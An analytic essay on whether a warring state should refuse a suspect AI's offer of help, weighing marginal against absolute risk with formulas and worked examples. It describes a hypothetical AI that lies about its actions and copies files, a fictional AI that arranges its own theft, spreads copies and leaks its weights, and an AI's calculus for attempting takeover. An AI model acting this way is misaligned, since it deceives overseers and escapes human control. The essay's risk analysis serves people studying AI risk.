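# Whether refusing a suspect AI's help actually reduces AI risk

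## What does a faction compare when a suspect AI offers help?

A faction is a state, army, party, company or other human group in conflict with a rival. A suspect AI is one that the faction thinks may be pursuing aims of its own that conflict with human interests. When a suspect AI offers decisive help, the faction can either refuse or enlist the AI, which means accepting the help and handing over the access, resources or authority the AI needs to provide it. How much danger refusal removes depends on what the AI, the rival and everyone else do afterwards.

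Suppose state A is losing a war to state B and expects to hold out for another three months. An AI system contacts A's defence ministry and offers to find the gaps in B's air defences, break B's military codes and redesign A's drone factories. A's generals believe this would turn the war in A's favour. In return, the AI asks for A's largest data centre, a connection to the command network and authority to give orders to the factories. When A's engineers tested the system, it twice gave a false account of its own actions and once tried to copy files it had no use for. These results worry the engineers but fall well short of proving that the system is dangerous. A neighbouring state, C, is neutral, owns large data centres and worries about both A and B.

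### What A is afraid of

The engineers suspect misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. It can arise without anyone intending it. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment the review describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither system was dangerous, but A worries that something similar went wrong in a system that can plan a war.

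Faction A fears AI takeover, which Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He distinguishes this from some humans using AI to seize power for themselves. If B enlisted the AI and it did exactly what B's generals wanted, A would lose the war and perhaps its independence, but people would still be in charge. A catastrophe here means an outcome in which the AI gains lasting control over people or destroys them on a vast scale, and it would fall on B's population as well as A's.

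Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bales himself guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, and he calls the case for the most radical forms of disempowerment speculative. A's ministers have to answer before they can settle this dispute, so they can only estimate how likely the outcome is and ask how their answer changes that probability.

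Enlisting the AI would change the risk by giving the AI more access. The international review names three conditions for a severe loss of control: the AI has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has, or can get, the access and opportunity to cause harm. Faction A can't change the AI's capabilities or propensities. It controls only part of the access: one data centre, one command network and some factories. If A refuses the AI's help, it withholds these, but the AI's capabilities, propensities and other access stay the same.

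### The comparison with zero

The ministers' advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if A enlists the AI. The ministers might reason that if A refuses, it has no part in any catastrophe, so refusing spares the world a 20 per cent risk.

The conclusion does not follow, because subtracting zero from 20 assumes that the risk after a refusal is zero, which nobody has shown. Even if A contributes nothing to a catastrophe, one could still happen, with or without somebody else's help.

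The zero comes from the usual way of estimating how much AI adds to an existing danger, which starts with the danger as it would be without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a scenario without language models, relying heavily on historical frequencies, and then works out how much the models add. The paper notes that this applies differently to loss of control, where there is no such starting figure. Without AI there can be no AI takeover, so zero is a reasonable figure for takeover risk in a world without AI. But A is deciding whether to enlist a system that already exists and will still exist if A refuses.

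If A refuses the AI's help, one of three things can happen. The AI may remain without a human partner. B may enlist it, perhaps to finish the war quickly or because B fears A will change its mind. Or C may enlist it, because C sees a chance to overtake both neighbours while they fight.

In each of these cases, the AI might also act without any faction's consent by breaking into computer systems, copying itself to new machines or acquiring money and weapons. It could do this even while working for B. But an AI that could do these things would not necessarily try. Joe Carlsmith argues in a 2025 essay that an AI would seek power only if power were useful to its goals and the attempt looked better to it than its best alternative. That comparison depends on its chance of success, what it would gain, what it would have to do along the way and how bad failure would be. An AI with a "decisive strategic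 advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, would hardly need A's data centre. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have this advantage if capabilities rose very fast, but he does not think it obvious. For a weaker AI, access granted by a state could determine whether an attempt succeeds.

An estimate of the risk after a refusal has to weight each of these possibilities by its likelihood. The result could be close to zero, close to 20 per cent, or above 20 per cent if B would be more careless with the AI than A.

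### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

A's ministers confused absolute risk with marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk and marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline. For A, absolute risk is the whole probability of catastrophe, whoever contributes to it, and marginal risk is the difference that A's own choice makes to that probability. The baseline is the situation with which the choice is compared, and a figure for marginal risk is meaningless without a stated baseline. The paper lists baselines in use or under discussion for AI models, including human performance at the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, a company's previous model and a competitor's model.

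The choice of baseline can make the same decision look grave or harmless. If the AI will work for only one partner, and any partnership carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, then faction A's acceptance adds 20 percentage points of risk when the AI would otherwise sit idle and harmless, but adds none when faction B would otherwise enlist it tomorrow. A therefore has to find out what would happen if it refused. The absolute risk after acceptance is 20 per cent in both cases, so a marginal risk of zero does not mean that accepting is safe.

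Percentages can also mislead when they describe relative changes in risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that an increase in risk should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If an adviser tells A's ministers that refusing "halves the risk", that might mean a fall from 20 per cent to 10 per cent or from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and only the first would justify giving up much in the war.

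In deciding whether to accept the AI's help, A should compare what would actually happen if it accepted with what would actually happen if it refused. A world without AI is the wrong baseline, and so is the situation at the time of the offer, which won't last because B's army is advancing and the AI may be talking to C. The drawback of the right comparison is that A has to forecast how other people will behave.

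A party that correctly predicts that others will behave dangerously may still add nearly as much risk as it would alone. The blog post *marginal risk is bs*, whose author regards the whole idea as an excuse to keep building dangerous AI, imagines a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each month. If ten other laboratories were just as careless and their accidents were independent, their combined risk would be about 9.6 per cent a month, and the eleventh laboratory would raise it to about 10.5 per cent. Although it is only one of eleven, that laboratory would add about 0.9 percentage points, almost as much as the 1 point it would add alone.

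Whether A's refusal would reduce the risk depends on how many factions the AI can serve. If it can serve only one, B's acceptance would take the place of A's. If it can serve several at once, A's acceptance would give it a second data centre and a second command network. Williams and colleagues expect risks of this kind to accumulate. They write that if one risky model carries a 1 per cent chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models could double it, and several escaped models might make one another worse. A single AI with two partners is a somewhat different case, because its aims are the same in both places and the chances are not independent, but the second partner would still give a hostile system more access.

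### Three ways of refusing

A can refuse in more than one way, with different consequences. The simplest is to send the AI away and tell nobody. This keeps A's desperation secret and avoids alerting B that decisive help is on offer. But the AI can still make the same offer to B and C, whose engineers will start from nothing.

A can instead decline the offer and warn others by publishing it along with the test results. A warning matters most when the danger is hard to see. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups could use AI to seize power, raises the possibility that plotters would unwittingly rely on a deceptively misaligned system, succeed for a time and then lose power to it. It adds that people are less likely to use a system whose misalignment is obvious. A's test results could make any misalignment in the AI somewhat more obvious, but B has good reason to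 suspect that a warning from an enemy is a trick.

The most demanding form of refusal is to decline the help and also act to contain the AI, by cutting its network connections, pressing its owner to lock it down, and asking hosting companies to delete copies of it. Only this form directly affects both what the AI can do alone and who else can enlist it. It takes money and skilled people, which A is short of. On Carlsmith's account, an AI compares trying to take power with its best alternative, so an AI that expects deletion has less to lose by trying. A clumsy attempt at containment might therefore prompt the AI to try to take power.

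### Where the AI is when it makes the offer

How much these refusals can achieve depends on where the AI starts. Suppose first that its owner has it contained, so that it runs on the owner's machines and the owner decides what it can reach and what it may do. Refusal is most effective in this case, because if A refuses and the owner keeps the AI contained, B and C can get it only by theft or with the owner's consent. The owner may be A itself or a company under A's laws.

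An AI that already has copies running on machines outside anyone's control is a different problem. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on US defence planning, treats a powerful rogue AI as a new class of threat actor that has unfamiliar motives and might be impossible to deter or threaten. If faction A refuses such an AI's help, it keeps the AI out of its own data centre but doesn't take away anything the AI already has.

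B may have stolen a copy of the AI, or C may be running one. The AI could still offer to help A, since an AI with aims of its own has no particular reason to be loyal to its current host. If A refuses, the AI still has its existing partner, so the effect of refusing depends on how much a second partner would add.

A faction may be wrong about which of these positions it is in. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario written as a forecasting exercise, takes one misaligned AI through all three positions within about two months. The AI, Agent-4, starts at its American developer. It expects to be found out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. American tests then lead the President to order a shutdown, and the government publishes a redacted report of the results. This refusal includes both a warning and containment, but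 it stops Agent-4 only in the United States, because Washington does not know about the theft. The Chinese developer's experts read the published results and lean towards thinking Agent-4 is trustworthy, partly because their own misaligned AI steers them that way. They still freeze their copies as a precaution, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to data centres around the world. It later leaks its own weights, the files that anyone with enough computing power needs to run it, and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It concedes that they are right not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less.

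The scenario is a coherent story in which a government refuses the AI's help in the strongest way it can, for good reasons, and still removes much less risk than it believes. It is not evidence that any of this would happen.

### Crediting refusal with too much or too little

That government's mistake is to compare the risk of accepting help with zero, as if refusing left no risk. A might lose the war believing it had spared the world a 20 per cent risk, when it had reduced the risk by only two or three percentage points. It might also relax, because ministers who think a refusal has ended the danger have no reason to warn C or look for copies of the AI.

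The opposite error is to give refusal too little credit. "B will take it if we don't" is a forecast, but under pressure A can easily treat it as a fact. B may have suspicions of its own, or may be watching to see what A does. The AI may also be able to use two partners better than one. If A ignores these possibilities and assumes that somebody will enlist the AI anyway, its own acceptance appears to add no risk.

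AI companies face a version of this when they compare their models with their competitors'. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers measure each new model against the riskiest ones already available, each increment can appear safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the point most relevant to A and B, which is that if each company counts the systems it expects from its rivals, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Similarly, A's and B's ministers each accept the AI's help because the other side would have accepted it, and the AI ends up with two partners when it might have had none.

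## How much risk does a refusal remove?

A's ministers can guard against giving refusal too much or too little credit by writing the comparison out. It takes four probabilities.

- *a* is the risk of catastrophe if A enlists the AI.
- *b* is the risk if some other faction enlists it instead.
- *s* is the risk without a partner, the probability of catastrophe if no faction enlists the AI.
- *r* is the replacement probability, the chance that someone else enlists the AI if A refuses.

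The three risks are absolute risks, so *a* includes whatever the AI might do behind A's back while it works for A.

Suppose to begin with that the AI offers exclusive help, which means that it can help only one faction and that A, by accepting, keeps B and C from having it. If A accepts, the risk is *a*. If A refuses, the risk is *b* with probability *r*, and *s* with probability 1 − *r*. Refusal therefore removes

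*a* − *rb* − (1 − *r*)*s*

which is the same as

(1 − *r*)(*a* − *s*) + *r*(*a* − *b*).

With probability 1 − *r*, nobody takes A's place and the risk drops from *a* to *s*. With probability *r*, somebody does, and the risk goes from *a* to *b*, which may be lower than *a*, higher or the same.

The same subtraction appears in career advice. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She has probably saved fewer than 100 people, because another surgeon would likely have taken the job otherwise. But the organisation came to give this argument less weight, partly because a skilled job that one person turns down often stays empty, which makes *r* lower than the argument had assumed.

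### One partner at a time

A's advisers estimate the risk of accepting the AI's help, *a*, at 0.20. Suppose B would run the same risk, so *b* is also 0.20. Suppose also that the AI has a 0.80 chance of finding another partner if A refuses (*r*), and that the risk is 0.05 if it finds none (*s*). The risk after a refusal is then 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.17. Refusal removes 3 percentage points of risk, all from the 20% chance that the AI finds no partner.

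If B would handle the AI more recklessly than A and *b* is 0.30, A's refusal raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.25. If B would handle it better and *b* is 0.10, refusal lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.09. Refusal makes no difference to the risk when *b* is just under 0.24, so B has to be only about 4 points more dangerous than A before A's refusal makes a catastrophe more likely.

The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice and compared the risk of building an atomic bomb with zero. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, recounts that Robert Oppenheimer told him a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the oceans or the air. Compton later said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "the final curtain on mankind". The risk was indeed zero if nobody built a bomb. But the Americans were building one largely because they feared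 that Germany would, and if such a reaction had been possible, a German bomb would have started it as surely as an American one. Stopping the American project might therefore have led to Nazi rule and then the same catastrophe. With *b* equal to *a* and *s* at zero, stopping would have reduced the risk by only (1 − *r*)*a*.

### Several partners at once

Software is easy to copy, so the assumption that only one party has an AI's help will often be false. Rivals already use the same systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group misused the company's models, and a few months later Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had the company's model Claude on its classified networks.

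Suppose B or C will join with probability 0.80 even when A accepts, and that the risk with two partners is 0.30. The risk is then 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.28 if A accepts and still 0.17 if A refuses. Refusing therefore lowers the risk by 11 percentage points, nearly four times as much as when the help was exclusive, although A's estimate of B has not changed.

The figure of 0.30 is a guess between two limits. If a second partner gave the AI nothing it could use, the risk would stay at 0.20. If the two partnerships carried independent risks of 0.20 each, the chance that at least one ended in catastrophe would be 0.36. Since the AI has the same aims in both partnerships, the true figure should lie between these limits.

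Let *d* be the risk with two partners. When others are as likely to join after an acceptance as after a refusal, refusal removes (1 − *r*)(*a* − *s*) + *r*(*d* − *b*). If B joins, it has the AI whether or not A refuses, so A's refusal removes the risk that A would add to B's, however their records compare. This weakens the argument that A should accept because B is reckless. If *b* is again 0.30 and *d* is 0.35, A's refusal removes 7 points of risk, whereas it added 5 when help was exclusive. A could still argue that two partners are safer than one, perhaps because its engineers would catch something that B's had missed, or because A would win quickly and shut B's copy down, but it would have to make that argument separately.

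*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* raises a similar doubt about comparisons with natural dangers. On one proposed test, an artificial risk of human extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from large asteroids, which is roughly one in a billion a year. The doubt is why one risk, even a distressingly high one, should justify taking another that people could easily avoid. A laboratory's work doesn't change the risk from asteroids, so any risk it creates is added to that one. Non-exclusive help likewise adds A's risk to B's, whereas exclusive help replaces B's risk with A's.

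Much of the theory of AI races assumes something close to exclusive help. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build an AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. It assumes that exactly one country will build it, which amounts to exclusive help with a replacement probability of 1. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the race stops when one state succeeds. The paper lists this as a limitation, since the loser might carry on and add to the danger. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also counts only the winner's AI. Its author says in the comments that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, then above some level of risk each side would do better to stop, regardless of what the other did. A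 should be cautious about applying these models' conclusions until it knows whether the AI can also work for B.

The AI may promise to work only for A, but that promise is weak evidence because the engineers have twice caught it giving a false account of its own actions. Physical limits are better evidence. For example, the owner may keep the only copy locked up, or the system may be so large that only one data centre in the region can run it.

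### Adding the war

The calculation so far leaves out what A loses by refusing. To include it, the ministers have to decide how bad defeat is compared with catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the two as equally bad but calls this probably unrealistic, because states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Suppose defeat by B counts as a loss of 1 and catastrophe as a loss of 10. If the AI's help cuts A's chance of defeat from 70 per cent to 30 per cent, the help is worth 0.4 on this scale.

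| What A assumes about a refusal | Risk that refusal removes | Cost of accepting | Value of the help | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk remains | 20 points | 2.0 | 0.4 | Refuse |
| Exclusive help, B as careful as A | 3 points | 0.3 | 0.4 | Accept |
| Help for several factions | 11 points | 1.1 | 0.4 | Refuse |

A refuses in the first row, accepts in the second and refuses in the third, though its opinion of the AI is the same in all three. A minister who assumes that refusal leaves no risk and one who knows that the AI can serve several factions would both refuse, but the first minister's assumption makes the case for refusal look almost twice as strong as it is. With these weights, A should refuse whenever refusal removes more than 4 points of risk.

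*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out a related threshold. If doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of doom is enough to make two rivals prefer that neither builds the AI. The post can count the whole risk because it assumes that nothing happens if both hold back. A is refusing alone, so it can count only the difference its refusal makes to the risk.

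A's weights are open to dispute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses "enmity" to mean how bad a team considers a rival's victory, on a scale from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as an AI disaster. A's weights correspond to an enmity of 0.1. At 0.5, the help would be worth 2.0, and A would be indifferent between accepting and refusing it even if refusal removed the whole 20 per cent risk. Leaders in a war may well feel more enmity than A does. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that they might accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction over a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. On A's scale, those prospects have expected harms of 1.0 and 0.99, so even a government with enmity as low as A's could be torn between them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that officials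 could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

The 0.4 must use the same baseline as the risk, so it should measure how much accepting lowers A's chance of defeat compared with refusing when B may have the AI. If the help is exclusive, refusing may give B a decisive weapon, which makes accepting more attractive. If both sides can have the AI, their gains partly cancel and the help is probably worth less than 0.4. The table also gives avoiding defeat its full value even if the AI ends up ruling everyone. If defeat no longer matters after a catastrophe, help that carries a 20 per cent risk is worth about 0.32, and accepting and refusing exclusive help come out almost equal.

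### When the danger drops out of the decision

Suppose B is certain to take the AI if A does not, the help is exclusive, and B would be as careful as A. Then *r* is 1, *b* equals *a*, and refusal removes no risk. A should accept the help for any military gain, however slight. The answer is the same whether *a*, the chance of catastrophe, is 2 per cent or 90 per cent.

The arithmetic is sound for a choice between accepting the AI's help and quietly refusing it, though the result is hard to believe at 90 per cent. Neither choice would make the world any safer, so a cabinet that believed this should look for a third option. If publishing the engineers' test results lowered *r* from 1 to 0.80, and *s* were still 0.05, refusing with a warning would remove 17 points. That is worth 1.7 on A's scale, four times the value of the AI's help.

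The result also depends on A being nearly certain that B would enlist the AI if A refused. With *a* and *b* at 0.90, a 5 per cent chance that nobody else would enlist it means that refusal removes a little over 4 percentage points of risk, which is just enough to make A refuse. With *a* and *b* at 0.20, the same 5 per cent chance means that refusal removes less than 1 point. The worse the AI looks, the more certain A must be that somebody else would enlist it before A can ignore the danger.

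### Would A be the more careful partner?

The strongest reason A can give for accepting exclusive help is that B would be worse, meaning that *b* is greater than *a*. In the worked example, refusal becomes the more dangerous choice only if *b* exceeds *a* by more than about 4 points. B's ministers will say that A would be worse, and the two governments cannot both be right.

A could support its claim to be the safer partner with a plan that says exactly what it would withhold from the AI. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies how to hand a risky decision, such as whom to treat, to an AI that may or may not share its designer's aims. The designer can cap how often the AI chooses treatment and limit what it learns about each person. The best limits let the AI have information of one kind, for example about who would benefit, but restrict information about who would come to harm,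 which a hostile AI could use to pick victims. By analogy, A might let the AI study B's air defences but hide the weak points in its own, and use the AI's designs for drone factories without letting it give the factories orders. A could then say that its partnership would be safer than one in which B handed over everything. But the AI asked A for the command network and authority over the factories. Granting both would remove much of what would have made A the careful partner, and if A grants neither, the help may no longer be worth 0.4.

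A's position in the war is a reason to doubt that it would be more careful than B. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can gain speed by skimping on safety. When teams know their own ability but not their rivals', the weaker ones take fewer precautions because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When nobody knows anyone's ability, all the teams settle on the same level of safety, which falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. At full enmity, and with ability varying over as wide a range as safety does, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which the leading state pauses out of caution and the one behind races on, hoping to overtake it. A is behind and has three months left, while B has time to spend a few weeks on tests. A government may have laws or officers that these models leave out,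 but the models give A little reason to assume that it would be safer than B. If B would take more care and *b* is 0.10, refusal removes 11 points.

Some evidence suggests that potential partners can differ a good deal in how much care they take. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, and overall scores ranged from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, where 4.0 is an A grade. The gap was much smaller on "existential safety", the category closest to A's problem, where no company did better than D+ and six of the nine failed. Nationality was a poor guide to how companies scored. One American, one Chinese and one European company failed overall, and the Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety a global problem, not a regional one.

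Even the overall ranking may exaggerate the differences. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the graders relied largely on public policies, research, reporting and what companies disclosed, along with a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the bottom four in the table, did not answer the survey. They may be less careful than the others, or they may just disclose less. A faces the same difficulty in judging B, whose precautions are probably secret. It imagines B's engineers as reckless because it doesn't know them as it knows its own.

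Better evidence would come from the same outside inspectors testing both sides, or from how each side had behaved in earlier emergencies. If A had once shut down a useful system during a battle because it failed a test, that would be better evidence than any policy A wrote after the AI made its offer. If B had kept a suspect system running in similar circumstances, A's case would be stronger still. Without such evidence, A should start with *b* equal to *a*, then try lower and higher values of *b*.

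### Which numbers move the answer

Every input here is illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance that an AI takes over after a government gives it a data centre. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that even for AI misuse, where historical data supply a starting figure, experts have to estimate how much AI adds. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the experts give a low, a high and a best estimate for each quantity, and a simulation carries the uncertainty through to the result. To see whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging for estimates about cyberattacks, which have a long record, but an expert on AI takeover has no such record to check *s* against.

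Surveys don't supply the missing figure. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for a state that races, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. Those answers concern the arrival of advanced AI in general, but A needs a figure for one AI, with one set of test results, in one war.

The table can still show which guesses matter. It starts from exclusive help with *a* and *b* at 0.20, *s* at 0.05 and *r* at 0.80, and changes one assumption at a time. In the starting case, refusal removes 3 points.

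| What changes | Range | Points that refusal removes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a partner (*s*) | 0 to 0.15 | 4 to 1 |
| Danger from any single partnership (*a* and *b* together) | 0.10 to 0.40 | 1 to 7 |
| Replacement probability (*r*) | 0.50 to 0.95 | 7.5 to 0.75 |
| B's carelessness (*b* alone) | 0.10 to 0.30 | 11 to −5 |
| Others join with probability 0.80 even if A accepts; risk with two partners (*d*) | 0.20 to 0.36 | 3 to about 16 |

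The risk without a partner matters least here, because it counts only in the one case in five where nobody replaces A. It would matter far more if the replacement probability, *r*, were low. A small change in *r* can reverse A's decision. With the 4-point threshold from the war, A accepts when *r* is 0.80 and refuses when it is 0.70. No intelligence service can predict a rival cabinet's behavior that precisely, so a minister who wants the help can easily settle on the higher figure.

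A's engineers will probably want to spend the remaining weeks running more tests on the AI. Those tests mostly change *a* and *b* together, and quadrupling both changes the answer by 6 points. Learning how B would handle the AI could change it by 16 points, and learning whether the AI can work for both sides at once could change it by nearly as much.

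## Could the AI cause the catastrophe without a human partner?

A's advisers guessed that the risk of catastrophe without a human partner, *s*, is 0.05. If the AI could do as much alone as with A's help, refusing would weaken A's defence without making anyone safer. The ministers therefore need to know what they would give the AI and whether it could get it some other way.

### What a partner supplies

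Computing power is probably the easiest thing to get without A. An AI could rent machines if it had money, or run copies of itself on other people's machines if it could break into their networks. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. An AI in hiding could run far fewer, spread across machines whose owners might notice the load and wipe them. In A's largest data centre, it could run as many copies as the hardware could support without the load drawing attention.

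Physical labor and weapons are harder to get. Forethought describes one way, which is to hack into robots and autonomous weapons that an army has already deployed. That works only if some army has deployed a great many, and building robots that match people at every task still requires significant technical progress. Until such robots exist, an AI needs people to mine, build, repair and fight. It could hire or trick a few, but hardly enough to run an arms industry. A human partner would give it factories at once. An AI might need less labor if it were trying only to destroy, not to rule.

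An AI cannot give itself legal protection, though it might get some by working through a company whose staff don't know they are working for it. If A enlists the AI, the police guard its machines, and an engineer who switches them off in wartime would be treated as a saboteur. The same applies to trusted access. An AI that breaks into A's command network loses its access when somebody finds it. With a login from the defence ministry, it would have no need to hide, and officers would act on its advice, which they would never do for an intruder.

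An escaped AI may already have some protection from shutdown. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally stop such a system by cutting its electricity. Officials might not know where the AI was running, they would realistically have to go through the courts, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They think a shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. An AI in A's data centre might fit that description, but A's army would be guarding its power supply.

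Finally, a human partner would divide the AI's opposition. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's study of coups, explains how a tenth of an army can seize a country. The other nine-tenths may all dislike the plotters, but if each soldier thinks the rest support them, nobody resists. An AI that attacked everyone at once would give A and B a common enemy, whereas one that fought for A would have A's soldiers on its side, and warnings from B would sound like enemy propaganda. Without a partner, an AI could still forge orders and spread rumours, but it would struggle to make half the combatants want it to survive.

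### When an AI would try alone

An AI with the means to take over might still prefer its best alternative to doing so. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who has an even chance of stealing about $10 million from her company and getting away with it, but who might mind lying, fear prison or like her job.

The AI's choice is simplest when an attempt at takeover would very probably succeed and many routes to it are open. The AI can then ignore the consequences of failure, and its scruples do little to stop it, since an AI that won't lie can look for a route that needs no lies. It will take over if it even slightly prefers ruling the world to its best alternative, and running in A's data centre doesn't change that preference. So *s* is nearly as large as *a*, and refusal removes almost none of the risk, even if no other faction steps in.

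In an earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith stressed that this case assumes an extraordinarily capable AI. He added that even such an AI would have to want the particular takeover it could achieve. For example, someone who would gladly rule a flourishing kingdom may not want to rule one he must first destroy with nuclear weapons.

When takeover is not easy, the AI has to weigh its chances. Let *q* be its chance of success, *V* the value it places on succeeding, after allowing for what it would have to do on the way, *F* the value it places on failing, and *N* the value of its best alternative. If it reasons roughly in expected values, as Carlsmith assumes for simplicity, it tries when

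*qV* + (1 − *q*)*F* > *N*

which is the same as

*q* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and the best alternative to trying 20. The AI tries if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If failure is worth −60 instead, it waits until the chance is above 50 per cent.

This cut-off can make *s* much smaller than the AI's chance of winning alone. With a threshold of 20 per cent, an AI with a 10 per cent chance of winning alone never tries, so its contribution to *s* is about zero. If A's factories and command network raised its chance to 40 per cent, it would try. Refusal would then remove 40 percentage points of risk, even though the AI could never have been trusted. The AI might overrate its chances and try alone anyway. Refusal reduces risk most against an AI of middling strength, which would probably lose alone but might win with a state's help.

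Two complications push *s* up. The first is that an AI too weak to act alone this year may wait. Carlsmith thinks that if AI development continues unabated, humanity's hold on power will probably come to depend on AIs choosing not to seize it and on people's efforts to restrict what AIs can do. A's advisers therefore have to say what period their 0.05 covers, because the figure could be tiny for the three months of the war and large for the next ten years.

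An AI without a human partner may still have AI partners. Copies of one system probably share its aims, although Carlsmith notes that each copy might want power only for itself. AIs with different aims might strike a deal. A potential partner that another company trained by quite different methods is more likely to have stayed loyal to people. A could lower *s* by keeping the AI away from its own copies, which is easier than containing every copy in the world.

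### What the offer reveals

The AI asked A for a data centre, a network connection and authority over factories. This request is some evidence that it lacks them and could not easily take over without them.

The offer is only weak evidence that the AI can't take over alone, though, because the AI gives up little by asking. Suppose the engineers believed before the offer that there was a 10 per cent chance the AI could take over alone. Suppose also that an AI that strong would make such an offer 30 per cent of the time, and a weaker one 60 per cent. The offer should then lower the engineers' estimate to about 5 per cent. If strong and weak AIs were equally likely to ask, the engineers would learn nothing about the AI's strength from the offer.

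A strong AI might ask for A's help to save time. Taking over in three months instead of three years matters if a rival AI is catching up or if the strong AI's owner plans to retrain it. It might also want more certainty. Raising its chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the risk of failure by nine-tenths, which matters a lot if it expects to be deleted for failing. A's consent could also spare the AI a fight that would wreck the factories it hopes to use. And an AI that is somewhat reluctant to steal would find it easier to accept a data centre than to take one.

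So a bargain probably helps the AI, but the help may be far from enough to turn failure into success. A's refusal might only delay a takeover or make it slightly less likely. A delay has some value if A and its neighbours use the time to find the AI's copies.

The offer may also have an innocent explanation. Developers train AI systems to be helpful, and an AI that wanted only to help A win would need factories too. The engineers can't tell from the list of requests which explanation is right, especially since the AI has twice given them false accounts of itself.

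### What AI systems can now do unaided

Direct evidence about *s* comes mostly from hacking tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

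A system with these abilities could plausibly steal computing power and access for itself, at least from an organisation that wasn't watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists Zero Energy's lack of a security team among the test's limits, along with a setup error that gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that limit the public version. Earlier in the year, AISI had noted that its simulations lacked active defenders and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Setting off alerts would be a problem for an AI that has to stay hidden for months.

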